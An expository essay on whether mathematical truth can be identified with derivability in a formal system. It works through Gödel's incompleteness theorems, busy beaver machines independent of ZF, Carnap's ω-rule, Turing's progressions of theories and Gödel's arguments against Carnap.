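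Arithmetic can express whether a machine halts. A single number can encode the machine's state, its position and the marks on its tape at any moment, because this information is finite. One number can also encode a list of numbers. For example, 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600 encodes the list 3, 1, 2, and factorising 600 recovers the list. A run that ends is a finite list of such moments, so it has a code number, and "M halts" is equivalent to "there is a number that encodes a run of M from a blank tape to a halt". Gödel showed how to write sentences of this sort using only logical signs, numerals, addition and multiplication.

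Suppose a machine L prints all the true sentences of arithmetic and nothing else. For any machine M, either the sentence that M halts or the sentence that M never halts is true, so we could find out whether M halts by running L until it prints one of them. But no machine can settle this for every M, so no machine lists exactly the truths of arithmetic. Therefore, no formal system has exactly these truths as its theorems.

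This argument assumes that, for each M, either "M halts" or "M never halts" is true, which some formalists deny. It also assumes that the subject includes both addition and multiplication of natural numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* lists some subjects to which the argument does not apply. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a formal system for addition alone is complete, and Tarski later did the same for the first-order theories of the real numbers and of Euclidean geometry. In these areas, the derivability thesis at least correctly identifies which sentences are true.

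In arithmetic, a true statement about whether M halts can be underivable only if M never halts. If M halts, its run is finite, and even a weak system can derive that M halts by working through the steps. If M never halts, there is no finite run to check, so a proof needs some other argument. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes in *Busy Beaver Updates* that Turing's result rules out any systematic method for finding these proofs, and that Gödel's implies that any fixed theory lacks some of them.

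Pascal Michel (2009), in *The Busy Beaver Competition*, describes a machine M that never halts, although a given consistent system F cannot derive this. M lists the theorems of F and halts if it finds the sentence "M never halts". (A standard result, the recursion theorem, allows a machine to use its own description in this way.) If M halted, F would derive that M never halts. F would also derive that M halts, by working through the run, and so would be inconsistent. Since F is consistent, M never halts. F does not derive that M never halts, because M would then find that theorem and halt.

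### Gödel's first theorem

Gödel obtained his result in 1931, before Turing had defined his machines. In its modern form, it applies to every formal system F that contains Robinson arithmetic (Q) or into which Q can be translated. Three of Q's seven axioms state that 0 is not the successor of any number, that numbers with the same successor are equal, and that every number except 0 is a successor. The other four define addition and multiplication, with two equations for each. Q is too weak to derive the statement that 0 + x = x for every x. PA adds the principle of induction to Q, and both theories can be translated into set theory.

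For every such F, a machine can construct a sentence G of which the following holds:

- If F is consistent, F does not derive G.
- If F is 1-consistent, F does not derive ¬G.

A system is 1-consistent if, whenever it derives that some number has a property that a machine can check for each number, some number does have that property. A system that is not 1-consistent may derive that a machine halts when that machine runs forever.

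The construction of G takes four steps.

1. Give each formula, and each finite list of formulas, a code number, in such a way that a machine can find the number from the symbols and the symbols from the number.
2. Write an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that is true when x is the number of a derivation in F of the formula with number y. Since checking a derivation is mechanical, F derives either Prf(m, n) or ¬Prf(m, n), whichever is correct, for any particular numbers m and n. Let Prov(y) abbreviate ∃x Prf(x, y), "the formula with number y has a derivation".
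3. For any formula that has number n and a single free variable, replace the variable with the numeral for n. Let d(n) be the number of the resulting sentence.
4. The formula ¬Prov(d(x)) has a single free variable, x, and it has a number, b. Replace x with the numeral for b. The result, ¬Prov(d(b)), is G.

By the definition in step 3, d(b) is the number of the sentence that results from putting b into the formula with number b. That sentence is G. So if g is the number of G, F derives

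G ↔ ¬Prov(g).

The construction of G ensures only that G and ¬Prov(g) have the same truth value, which is all the proof needs. It does not ensure that they have the same meaning, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about describing G as a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, as popular accounts often do.

If F derives G, then some number m encodes the derivation, so F derives Prf(m, g), then Prov(g), and then ¬G, which makes F inconsistent. If F is consistent and derives ¬G, then F also derives Prov(g), which means that some number encodes a derivation of G. But no number does, and F derives ¬Prf(0, g), ¬Prf(1, g), ¬Prf(2, g) and so on, so F is not 1-consistent.

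In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for 1-consistency by using a different sentence. He replaced "has a derivation" with "has a derivation, and no derivation with a smaller number leads to the negation". If F is consistent, it derives neither the resulting sentence nor its negation.

A sentence that Gödel's theorem shows to be underivable in one system can be derived in another. Adding G to F as an axiom, for example, gives a system that derives G in one line. But the new system also meets the conditions of the theorem, so it has an underivable sentence of its own. The same happens however many axioms one adds, as long as the system stays consistent and a machine can still recognise the axioms.

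G is equivalent to the statement that G has no derivation in F. If F is consistent, G has no derivation, so it is true. If F is inconsistent, it derives every sentence, including G, so G is false. G is therefore true exactly if F is consistent, and nobody has better grounds for believing G than for believing that F is consistent. This means that an opponent of the derivability thesis who relies on the Gödel sentence of PA has to believe that PA is consistent. That belief is hardly controversial, and a defender of the thesis who rejects it will find little use in equating truth with derivability in PA, since an inconsistent PA would make every sentence "true".

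### A machine with 215 states

Gödel sentences are long and look contrived when written out. The busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó posed in 1962, gives several smaller examples. BB(n) is the number of steps taken by the longest-running of the Turing machines with n states and two symbols that halt when started on a blank tape. BB(2) is 6 and BB(5) is 47,176,870.

The usual axioms of set theory are those of Zermelo–Fraenkel (ZF), or ZFC if they include the axiom of choice. They suffice for nearly all the mathematics that people do. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes a machine that in effect searches the derivations of ZF and halts if it finds one ending in 0 = 1. As of early November 2026, the smallest known version was Vladimir Reshetnikov's from 21 October, which has 215 states. Its table has 430 entries, one for each combination of state and symbol, and would fit on a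 few pages.

If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever, but ZF does not derive that it does. Deriving this would amount to deriving ZF's own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do, by Gödel's second theorem. Nor does ZF derive that the machine halts, provided that ZF is 1-consistent. Adding the axiom of choice makes no difference, because ZFC and ZF prove exactly the same machines to be non-halting. PA derives neither claim either, because ZF derives a translation of every theorem of PA.

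If ZF could derive the value of BB(215), it could settle after all whether the machine halts, by proving that the machine is still running after that many steps. So ZF cannot derive the value of BB(215), even though on the usual view it is a definite whole number.

The first machine of this kind, which Adam Yedidia and Aaronson published in 2016, had 7,910 states and relied on a result of Harvey Friedman's for which no proof has appeared. By August 2025 Andrew Wade had reduced the number of states to 432. The record then fell four times in ten days in October 2026, to 335, 254, 230 and 215, and a proof checker has verified each of the last three machines. Part of the reduction comes from choosing better axioms. The 230-state machine uses a theory that is consistent if and only if ZFC is. According to a post by the mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026), this theory seems to need only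 one axiom pattern.

Nobody knows how small such a machine can be. ZF can establish BB(5), so the smallest n for which it cannot establish BB(n) lies between 6 and 215, and Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that finding BB(6) requires determining whether a six-state machine called Antihydra halts. Antihydra in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It halts if the odd numbers in the sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. This looks extremely unlikely, because odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, but as of late November 2026 nobody had proved that it never halts. The lack of a proof does not make Antihydra an example of incompleteness, because there may be a proof in ZF that nobody has found.

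The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows that a long history of failed attempts to prove a statement is unreliable evidence that it cannot be derived. The hypothesis too is equivalent to the statement that a certain machine never halts. It was a standard example of a problem that might be undecidable until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof in Lean, as Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026). For the 215-state machine, by contrast, there is a proof that ZF cannot settle whether the machine halts if ZF is 1-consistent.

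### Truth in one system and truth in another

Curry's view seems unaffected by this, since he holds that an elementary proposition is true only in a system. Let N be the sentence that the 215-state machine never halts. N is not true in ZF, but it is true in any system that derives it, such as ZF with N as an extra axiom.

If ZF is consistent, it does not derive N, so adding ¬N as an axiom also gives a consistent system. In ZF with ¬N it is true that the machine halts, and in ZF with N it is true that it never does. Curry places no restrictions on axioms, so he has no reason to prefer either system. But there is only one machine, with one table and one way of starting. If ZF is consistent, a computer simulation of the machine will never halt, whichever axioms the person running it adopts.

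Curry might require that a system derive nothing false about which machines halt. This would exclude ZF with ¬N, whose interpretations all contain "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. But whether a claim about halting is true is a different question from whether a system derives it, so anyone who uses this requirement to choose between systems already has a second notion of truth. Alternatively, Curry could deny that N has anything to do with the machine and treat it as an uninterpreted string. Then he could no longer explain why people who derive "this program never halts" in a system like PA can rely on the program to keep running. This is a serious problem, because people use arithmetic this way when they verify software.

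### Carnap's infinite rule

Carnap knew about Gödel's theorems, and Gödel read drafts of *The Logical Syntax of Language*. Carnap responded to the theorems by allowing a rule, now called the ω-rule, that takes infinitely many premises. It yields ∀x A(x) from A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, with one premise for each natural number.

Even a system as weak as Q derives every true sentence of arithmetic once it has the ω-rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on formalism notes. Take N again, and let A(t) be the sentence that the 215-state machine has not halted by step t. If the machine never halts, every A(t) is true, and Q derives each one by working through the first t steps. The ω-rule then yields N. The same method works for more complicated sentences, starting from the simplest sentences, which Q settles by calculation. A true sentence that begins "there is a number" follows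 from a true instance, and a true sentence that begins "for every number" follows from all of its instances together.

But no machine can apply Carnap's ω-rule, because it would first have to finish deriving infinitely many premises. No shortcut will help, since a machine that listed everything derivable with the rule would list exactly the truths of arithmetic, and the halting argument shows that no machine can do that. So the rule makes arithmetical truth the same as derivability, but not the same as derivability by a machine.

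It also gives up most of what made the identification attractive. A formalist can explain how people know that 7 + 5 = 12 by pointing to a derivation they can read, but nobody can read a derivation with infinitely many premises. To know that one exists for N, a person has to know that A(t) is true for every t. That is what N states, so knowing that N is derivable is no easier than knowing that it is true.

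A restricted version of the rule requires only a program that produces a derivation of A(t) for any given t, instead of the infinitely many derivations themselves. Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959 that this restricted rule still yields every truth of arithmetic. But the rule is not mechanical, because applying it requires recognising which programs succeed for every t. No machine can do that in general, as it is another version of the halting problem.

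Carnap could accept these consequences more easily than most, because he was not trying to give mathematics secure foundations. Under his principle of tolerance, people may stipulate a stronger system and use it to prove a weaker one consistent. But someone who holds the derivability thesis because machines can check derivations cannot respond this way.

### Ever stronger systems

A defender of the thesis can keep each system mechanical and move to a stronger one when necessary, instead of adding an infinite rule. Mathematicians already do something like this. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer reported on a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, W. V. Quine's unusual set theory, is inconsistent. If New Foundations is consistent, it cannot derive that this machine never halts, but ZF, which is stronger, can.

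ZF cannot prove that the 215-state machine never halts, but the rules of Lean can. Mario Carneiro's *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) proves in Lean's underlying theory that ZF is consistent, adding only the law that every sentence or its negation holds. The machine halts only if ZF is inconsistent, so it never halts. Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) describes the full theory of Lean, which also has an axiom of choice, as consistent exactly if ZFC is consistent with the axiom that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove there are any. A person who doubts ZFC has at least as much reason to doubt that ZFC with this added axiom is consistent, so Carneiro's proof may not reassure someone who was worried about ZF.

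The process continues with stronger systems. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine, by Matthew House, that does for a set theory with much larger cardinals what the 215-state machine does for ZF. So the defender cannot pick one of these systems and identify truth with what it derives. But perhaps a sentence is true if some system in a suitable series derives it.

Turing investigated such series in 1939. The first system, PA₀, is PA itself. PA₁ adds to PA₀ the axiom that PA₀ is consistent, PA₂ adds to PA₁ the axiom that PA₁ is consistent, and so on. The system that combines all of these can then be extended with the axiom that it is consistent. The series can continue from there, but a machine must be able to recognise the axioms, so each later stage needs a program that lists the systems before it.

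Turing found that, for every machine M that never halts, some series of this kind derives that M never halts by going only one step past the first infinite stage. The proof relies on a trick in the choice of program, so the result may help the defender less than it seems to. A modern version of the proof goes as follows.

1. Write a program that runs M and lists systems at the same time. While M is running, the program lists PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and so on.
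2. Let S be the system that combines everything the program lists, and let S⁺ be S with the additional axiom that S is consistent. If M ever halts, the program lists S⁺ from then on.
3. In S, derive that if M halts, then S includes S⁺ and so derives its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, S is then inconsistent.
4. In S⁺, which has the axiom that S is consistent, conclude that M never halts.

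Since M never halts, S is the combination of PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and so on, and S⁺ is a good system. But to use S⁺ to find out whether M halts, a person must first know that S⁺ is a good system, and to know this from the program, they must already know that M never halts. The same recipe applied to a machine that does halt produces an inconsistent system, which also derives that the machine never halts.

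Solomon Feferman extended Turing's result in 1962. At each stage he added a stronger principle than consistency, roughly that if the previous system derives A(n) for every number n, then ∀x A(x). He showed that some path through the resulting systems derives every truth of arithmetic. Each system on the path is mechanical, but no machine can list the systems on such a path, because it could then list all their theorems, which are exactly the truths of arithmetic, and no machine can list those. The defender can therefore say that every arithmetical truth is derivable by some machine in an acceptable series, but must still explain what makes a series acceptable without appealing to truth.

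In a passage that Salmon (2001) quotes in *The Limits of Human Mathematics*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that any consistent machine capable of simple arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, and that the machine cannot produce this system's Gödel sentence, though we can see that the sentence is true. He concluded that minds are essentially different from machines. Hilary Putnam had already found the flaw in this argument. People can prove that if the system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, but the system can derive this conditional too. To go further, people need to know that the system is consistent. They may know this for PA, but it is far from obvious for a system complex enough to match everything that humans can prove. People also make mistakes about consistency. In 1935, Stephen Kleene and Rosser showed that Alonzo Church's first system of functions and logic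 derives every formula. Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in 1951, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole-number solutions of equations that it can never solve. The case against the derivability thesis doesn't require either alternative, because it concerns which sentences are true rather than who can know them.

### Sentences without truth values

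The halting argument requires that either "M halts" or "M never halts" is true. A defender of the thesis can reject this and hold that a sentence is true if the chosen system derives it, false if the system derives its negation, and otherwise neither. On this view there are no underivable truths, so Gödel's theorem does not show that any exist. The later Wittgenstein went further and denied that undecidable sentences have meaning.

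This reply is most plausible for set theory. The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen together showed that neither this hypothesis nor its negation follows from the ZFC axioms, if those axioms are consistent. There seems to be no natural way to extend the axioms to decide it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on formalism, this led Cohen and Abraham Robinson to despair of a realistic interpretation of higher set theory. Nothing a machine could ever do depends on whether the continuum hypothesis is true, and it is at least reasonable to think there is no fact of the matter.

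Even here, as with the group system, "the continuum hypothesis or its negation" would be true although neither part would be. Intuitionistic logic avoids this, but mathematicians who adopted it would lose many proofs they now accept.

The reply has a more serious problem with sentences about halting. Let N be the sentence that the 215-state machine never halts, and suppose someone holds that N has no truth value because ZF derives neither N nor ¬N. If the machine halted, its steps could be written out as a derivation of ¬N in ZF. So anyone who holds that ZF does not derive ¬N must accept that the machine never halts, which means accepting that N is true.

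## Facts about what the rules can never produce

A formalist who says that N has no truth value relies on the claim that ZF derives neither N nor ¬N. That claim is itself mathematical. It covers infinitely many possible derivations, and no run of a machine could confirm it. So the derivability thesis seems to rely on mathematical truths of the kind it was supposed to explain.

In *Strict formalism*, the mathematician Chow (2020) gives a very simple example, a formal system called Z. It has one axiom, the string 0, and one rule, which lets us derive x0 from any theorem x. Its theorems are therefore 0, 00, 000 and so on. Chow then "conjectures" that the string 1 is not a theorem of Z.

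Nobody doubts the conjecture. But a machine that lists the theorems of Z can print a billion lines and show only that 1 is not among the first billion theorems. To prove the conjecture, we have to reason about the machine's rules:

1. A derivation with one line consists of an axiom, and the only axiom is 0. So every derivation with one line contains only 0s.
2. Suppose that every derivation with n lines contains only 0s, and take any derivation with n + 1 lines. Its first n lines are themselves a derivation, so they contain only 0s. Its last line is either the axiom or an earlier line with a 0 added, so it contains only 0s too.
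3. By induction, every derivation of any length contains only 0s.
4. The string 1 does not consist of 0s, so no derivation ends in it.

Step 1 is uncontroversial because Z has only one derivation with one line. Step 2 holds for any n, so it covers derivations longer than anyone will ever write. It also uses the general fact that removing the last line of a derivation with more than one line leaves a derivation. Step 3 uses the principle of induction, which is not a rule of Z, to draw a conclusion about infinitely many derivations. Step 4 is the conclusion that none of these derivations ends in 1.

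PA derives a formula that expresses the conjecture, but Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, imagines a strict formalist called Stefan who can't learn anything about Z from this. Stefan can check any derivation but thinks that symbols have no meaning, so for him PA's derivation ends in just another string. He has the same trouble with a program that searches for positive whole numbers a and b such that a² = 2b². Other people know that the search will fail, because the square root of 2 is irrational. Stefan can only treat its failure as well confirmed, like a law of physics. He also can't explain why mathematicians are so good at predicting the results of manipulating symbols, which Chow calls the "unreasonable soundness" of mathematics.

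Chow suspects that few mathematicians, if any, are strict formalists. A more moderate defender of the derivability thesis would accept the induction, and might add that the conjecture is true because PA derives it. That explanation can't cover all true claims about what a system fails to derive, even when the system is as weak as Robinson arithmetic (Q).

Q derives "M halts" exactly when the machine M halts, because Q can derive each step of any run that ends, and it derives nothing false. If some formal system derived every true sentence of the form "Q does not derive A", and no false ones, a machine could find out whether any given M halts by running M while listing the system's theorems. Either M would halt or the sentence "Q does not derive 'M halts'" would appear in the list. But no machine can do this for every M, so there is no such system.

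Truths of the form "Q derives A" cause no such difficulty, because a machine can find the derivation and check it. The derivability thesis therefore accounts well for facts about what the rules produce, but not for facts about what they never produce.

### The game and the theory of the game

Chow's conjecture belongs to what Frege called "the theory of the game" rather than to the game itself. In chess, moving a bishop is part of the game, while the fact that a bishop starting on a white square never reaches a black one is part of the theory. No move expresses this fact. We prove it in much the same way as Chow's conjecture, by showing that the bishop starts on white and that every legal move keeps it on white.

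A machine can apply the rules without any theory of them, but the thesis that mathematical truth is derivability is itself part of such a theory, because it is about derivations in general.

Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine faced this problem in 1947, when they tried to develop a theory of formulas and proofs that mentioned only physical marks. To show that their definition of "formula" picks out the right marks, they argued that it gets the simplest parts of a formula right, then the next more complex parts, "and so on" up to the whole. Alan Weir points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on formalism that "and so on" needs something like induction on the complexity of formulas, which their approach does not provide. They had reached the equivalent of step 3 in the proof about Z.

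### Is Peano arithmetic consistent?

The claim that PA is consistent has the same form as Chow's conjecture. PA derives every formula if it derives a contradiction, so PA is consistent exactly if 0 = 1 is not one of its theorems. The simplest proof of this resembles the proof about Z, with "is true of the natural numbers" in place of "contains only 0s". The axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers, and the rules lead only from truths to truths. So every line of every derivation is true, and no derivation ends in 0 = 1, because it is false.

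Someone who thinks truth is just derivability in PA can't use this proof. On that view, the induction shows only that every theorem of PA is derivable in PA, which leaves open whether 0 = 1 is a theorem.

A few mathematicians have seriously doubted that PA is consistent. Chow recounts that Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, said in a 2010 lecture that he suspected someone might find an inconsistency. About a year later, Edward Nelson of Princeton announced a proof that even a small part of a much weaker system was inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error, and Nelson withdrew the proof, but he still called the consistency of PA "an open problem". Chow replies that mathematicians have proved PA consistent by any ordinary standard. The simple proof works in ZFC and in much weaker systems.

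The simple proof assumes that every formula of arithmetic, however complicated, is either true or false of the natural numbers. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen found a proof that avoids this assumption. It uses an ordering that Chow explains with nested lists. A list is either empty, written [], or a finite sequence of lists, such as [[], []]. The proof uses only lists in which, at every level of nesting, no member is larger than the one before it.

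We order lists like words in a dictionary, by the first place where they differ, and put a list before any longer one that begins with it. So [[[]]] is larger than every list of the form [[], [], …, []], however long. If we start at [[[]]] and keep moving to smaller lists, we must first move to one of these. If we choose the one with a million members, at most a million steps are left.

To prove that PA derives no contradiction, Gentzen needed the general principle that we cannot keep moving to smaller lists forever, whichever list we start from. In effect, he assigned a list to each derivation in PA and showed how to turn any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller list. Repeating this would produce smaller lists forever, which the principle rules out.

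People who reject these proofs have to give up a good deal of other mathematics. According to *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021), finitists who reject both Gentzen's principle and the higher-order constructions that Gödel used in another proof should doubt even the "Googolplex consistency" of PA. Harvey Friedman announced that if PA is inconsistent, so is a certain weak theory combined with the principle that every bounded infinite sequence of fractions has a subsequence whose terms get closer and closer together. Mathematicians use this principle routinely in analysis.

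None of these proofs avoids reasoning about infinitely many cases. *Classical Logic without Bivalance* (2025) gives another consistency proof for PA, but acknowledges that the proof uses ordinary induction over the natural numbers and should not count as progress on Hilbert's programme.

### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what a consistency proof can rely on. Let F be a formal system that includes PA, let Prov(A) be the formula Prov from the first theorem applied to A's number, and let Con(F) be ¬Prov(0 = 1). The theorem states that if F is consistent, F does not derive Con(F). The proof uses three facts about Prov:

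- If F derives A, then F derives Prov(A).
- F derives Prov(A → B) → (Prov(A) → Prov(B)).
- F derives Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)).

It also uses the sentence G from Gödel's first theorem, for which F derives G ↔ ¬Prov(G).

1. F derives G → ¬Prov(G), so by the first two facts it derives Prov(G) → Prov(¬Prov(G)).
2. By the third fact, F derives Prov(G) → Prov(Prov(G)).
3. In F, a derivation of a formula and a derivation of its negation together give a derivation of 0 = 1. So F derives Prov(G) → Prov(0 = 1), and therefore Con(F) → ¬Prov(G).
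4. Since ¬Prov(G) is equivalent in F to G, F derives Con(F) → G.
5. If F derived Con(F), it would also derive G. By the first theorem, no consistent F does this.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of PA's consistency in PA or in any system whose theorems are all theorems of PA. People often conclude that a proof has to assume more than PA does, but Chow points out that this isn't quite right. Gentzen's proof needs only a weak theory of arithmetic and his principle about lists, a combination that neither contains PA nor is contained in it.

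A derivation of Con(PA) in PA would not have reassured anyone that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent PA would derive every sentence, including Con(PA). This also limits how much a recent challenge to the usual reading of the theorem can help defenders of the thesis.

If PA is consistent, it derives "n does not encode a derivation of 0 = 1" for each particular number n. Artemov argues in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) that PA's consistency amounts to this series of sentences, and that Con(PA) is strictly stronger. Earlier, *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) gave a proof of consistency in informal arithmetic and argued that we can formalise it in PA.

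But an inconsistent PA would derive every sentence in the series too. To learn from the series that no derivation ends in 0 = 1, we have to know that what PA derives about each n is correct, and then generalize to all n.

### Gödel's case against Carnap

In the 1950s Gödel used his second theorem against a view he attributed to Carnap, that mathematics consists only of conventions about symbols. He wrote several drafts of a paper, "Is Mathematics Syntax of Language?", for a volume on Carnap, but was dissatisfied with them and never submitted one.

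*Carnap and the Ontology of Mathematics* (Marschall, 2020) reconstructs the main argument, which is due to Gödel. Suppose we add mathematics by convention to a consistent theory of physical objects. A convention about symbols should not settle any empirical question. But if the mathematical rules are inconsistent, the combined theory derives every sentence in its language, including Marschall's example, "there are seventeen blue tables in room R45". Gödel concluded that we can treat the rules as conventions only if we know that they are consistent. By his second incompleteness theorem, proving this requires mathematics that the rules do not supply. If we treat that mathematics as a convention too, we must also prove that it is consistent.

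Gödel had already made this complaint in a 1951 lecture, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Philosophical Argument About the Content of Mathematics*. To show that there are no mathematical facts, he said, "one has to use the very same mathematical facts" or equally complicated ones. He also considered relying on experience, since nobody has found a contradiction so far. He objected that mathematics would then express empirical facts, which is what the conventionalists wanted to avoid. (Szabó, who thinks that derivability is a physical fact, would not mind this.)

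A footnote in Gödel's draft *Is mathematics syntax of language?, II* applies even more directly to the derivability thesis. In it, Gödel discusses people who accept as mathematical truths only statements that a theorem follows from certain axioms. He points out that the consistency of the axioms is not a statement of this form, so these people can't know that their axioms are consistent, and without this knowledge mathematics largely loses its applications. He also found the restriction artificial because it admits only particular truths like 2 + 2 = 4, while he thought we see just as clearly that a + b = b + a for all whole numbers.

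Warren Goldfarb defended Carnap against the main argument. Gödel assumes that a sentence about tables makes the same empirical claim in every framework, but for Carnap its empirical content depends on the framework. An inconsistent framework is useless, but it makes no false predictions, because every sentence follows from its rules and so no sentence, including the one about seventeen blue tables, has empirical content.

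This answers Gödel's argument as he stated it, but it has a serious drawback. Michael Potter objects that if our language contained an unnoticed contradiction, then on Carnap's account we would never have said anything about the world. Since we can't be certain that our mathematics is consistent, we couldn't be certain that "this table is black" makes a claim about a table.

In a simpler defence of Carnap, Steve Awodey and André Carus argue that the rules only have to be consistent, not known to be consistent. Marschall notes that this assumes there is a fact about whether the rules are consistent. The dispute over the derivability thesis is about facts of this kind. The debate about Carnap himself continues. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2019) defends Gödel's two principal points but grants that Carnap's later position gave Gödel much of what he wanted.

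Carnap obtains mathematics from rules of syntax, but only by taking mathematics for granted when he reasons about the rules. Goldfarb admits that Carnap's position contains "a circle, or, better, a regress" (quoted in Marschall 2021, *Carnap and Beth on the Limits of Tolerance*). Goldfarb doesn't think this is fatal to Carnap, who had no foundational aims, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain mathematical truth in terms of something more basic.

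### The Tortoise and the machine

Another regress concerns how we get from rules to their consequences. In 1895 Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, described a conversation about two premises and a conclusion:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

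In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it. Achilles asks him to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and still does not accept Z, so Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. By the end, Achilles' notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

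The same thing happens if we try to replace a rule of a formal system with an axiom. In the group system's derivation of p(e, p(e, e)) = e, line 4 comes from lines 2 and 3 by modus ponens. If we remove modus ponens and add the axiom "if line 2, then if line 3, then line 4", we can't get line 4 from this axiom, because that would take two uses of modus ponens. If a system has no rules, its only theorems are its axioms, however many axioms about inference we add.

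Quine used a similar regress in 1936 against the view that logic is true by convention. There are infinitely many logical truths, so the conventions have to be general. One might be that whenever "if p then q" and p are true, q is true. To apply it to a particular case, we have to reason that it covers every case, that this is a case, and that it therefore applies here. This reasoning already uses logic, so in the words of Quine's *Truth by Convention*, quoted in Fox (2010), "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions".

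A defender of the derivability thesis can reply that a machine acts on its rules without having to infer anything from them. When Turing's example machine is in state 1, it prints 0 and moves right, without needing a premise that it must obey its table. The philosopher Peter Winch drew a similar lesson about people from Carroll's dialogue, writing that learning to infer "is learning to do something" (quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*). Some recent conventionalists answer Quine similarly by arguing that speakers follow rules of inference as they follow rules of grammar, without having to state them first.

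This is a good answer to the Tortoise. A machine that has lines 2 and 3 can write line 4 without any further premise, and so can a person. The answer also explains how a machine can produce one theorem after another. But it doesn't explain why the machine for Z never prints 1, because never printing 1 isn't something the machine does at any step. After a billion lines, its output matches that of a machine whose table makes it print 1 on line one billion and one. The machines differ in their tables, and we need an induction to conclude from the table for Z that its machine will never print 1.

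We could build a second machine that carries out the induction in PA and prints "1 is not a theorem of Z". But this output is correct only if 1 is not a theorem of Z, and that fact does not depend on what the second machine prints.

### Accepting facts about derivability

A defender of the thesis can concede that there are facts about what rules never produce, and that derivability does not explain them. Curry's science of formal systems in effect makes this concession, because it includes truths of the form "φ is not provable". The concession readmits much more of arithmetic than it may seem to.

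Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If there is a pair above some number n, Q derives by calculation that there is one. So there are infinitely many twin primes exactly if, for every n, Q derives "there is a pair of twin primes above n". Anyone who accepts that there are facts about what Q derives for every n must therefore accept that there is a fact about whether there are infinitely many twin primes.

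Quine showed in 1946 that we can define addition and multiplication in terms of joining strings together, given an alphabet of at least two letters. So if we can make general claims about strings, every sentence of arithmetic has a counterpart about strings that is true in the same circumstances. A general science of formal systems therefore contains the truths of arithmetic in another notation, and no machine can list all of those truths.

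Curry's position still has an advantage over ordinary platonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on formalism explains that formalists can reduce their commitments from the infinities of set theory to the smaller infinity of formulas and proofs. They don't have to believe that the continuum hypothesis is either true or false.

Formulas and proofs are also abstract, so Chow is puzzled that Leng, who rejects numbers because they are abstract, is apparently comfortable with facts about what follows from axioms. Katz (2020), in *Logic/syntax versus arithmetic*, suggests that rules of inference may seem safer to Leng because people can survey them. This is reasonable for the rules themselves and for a short derivation, but nobody can survey all the derivations in PA to check that none ends in 0 = 1.

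In 2011 a blogger proposed a more restrictive view called syntacticism, which holds that only formal systems exist in the platonist's sense. On this view, whether a given system derives a given string is a fact, but strings have no meaning, and no formal system can meaningfully express such facts. Logicians normally read Prov(S) as a formula about what PA derives. The blogger objects that they need a further theory to justify this reading, and then another to justify that theory.

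The blogger imagines a theory T with two axioms: "PA is consistent" and "PA proves that PA is consistent". By Gödel's second theorem, the two axioms can't both be true, but T derives each of them in one line. ZFC proves that if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. The blogger asks why we should believe what ZFC proves about PA rather than what T proves.

If T also includes ordinary arithmetic, it can carry out the proof of Gödel's second theorem and derive a contradiction, which is a good reason to reject it. But PA with ¬Con(PA) added as an axiom supports the blogger's point better. Like ZF with ¬N, this system is consistent if the original one is, but it falsely implies that PA derives 0 = 1. If we ask its supporters for the derivation, they can always say that it is longer than any we have checked. We can't reject this system as inconsistent, so we have to say that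 it is wrong about PA.

One of several objections from readers of the post was that the regress stops because people can learn PA directly, by practising with its symbols until they agree on which steps to accept. They can then compare ZFC's description of PA with the system they know, one axiom at a time. This seems right, and it gives us good reason to think that ZFC describes PA's axioms and rules correctly. But it doesn't by itself show whether ZFC is right about what those axioms and rules never produce.

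Other readers saw no need for platonism about formal systems. One said that theorems exist only once some person or machine has produced them, and that the blogger had mistaken a feature of human minds for a feature of the world. The blogger replied that something must explain why people and calculators reach the same results. Another reader thought the shared axioms and rules were enough to explain the agreement. That is plausible for the derivations people have carried out, but the blogger also believes there are facts about derivations that nobody will ever attempt.

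The claim "no proof of 0 = 1 exists in PA" has testable consequences, because it implies that every search for such a proof will fail. This holds even if, as one reader objected, "a proof exists" has no testable consequences unless someone says when the proof will appear.

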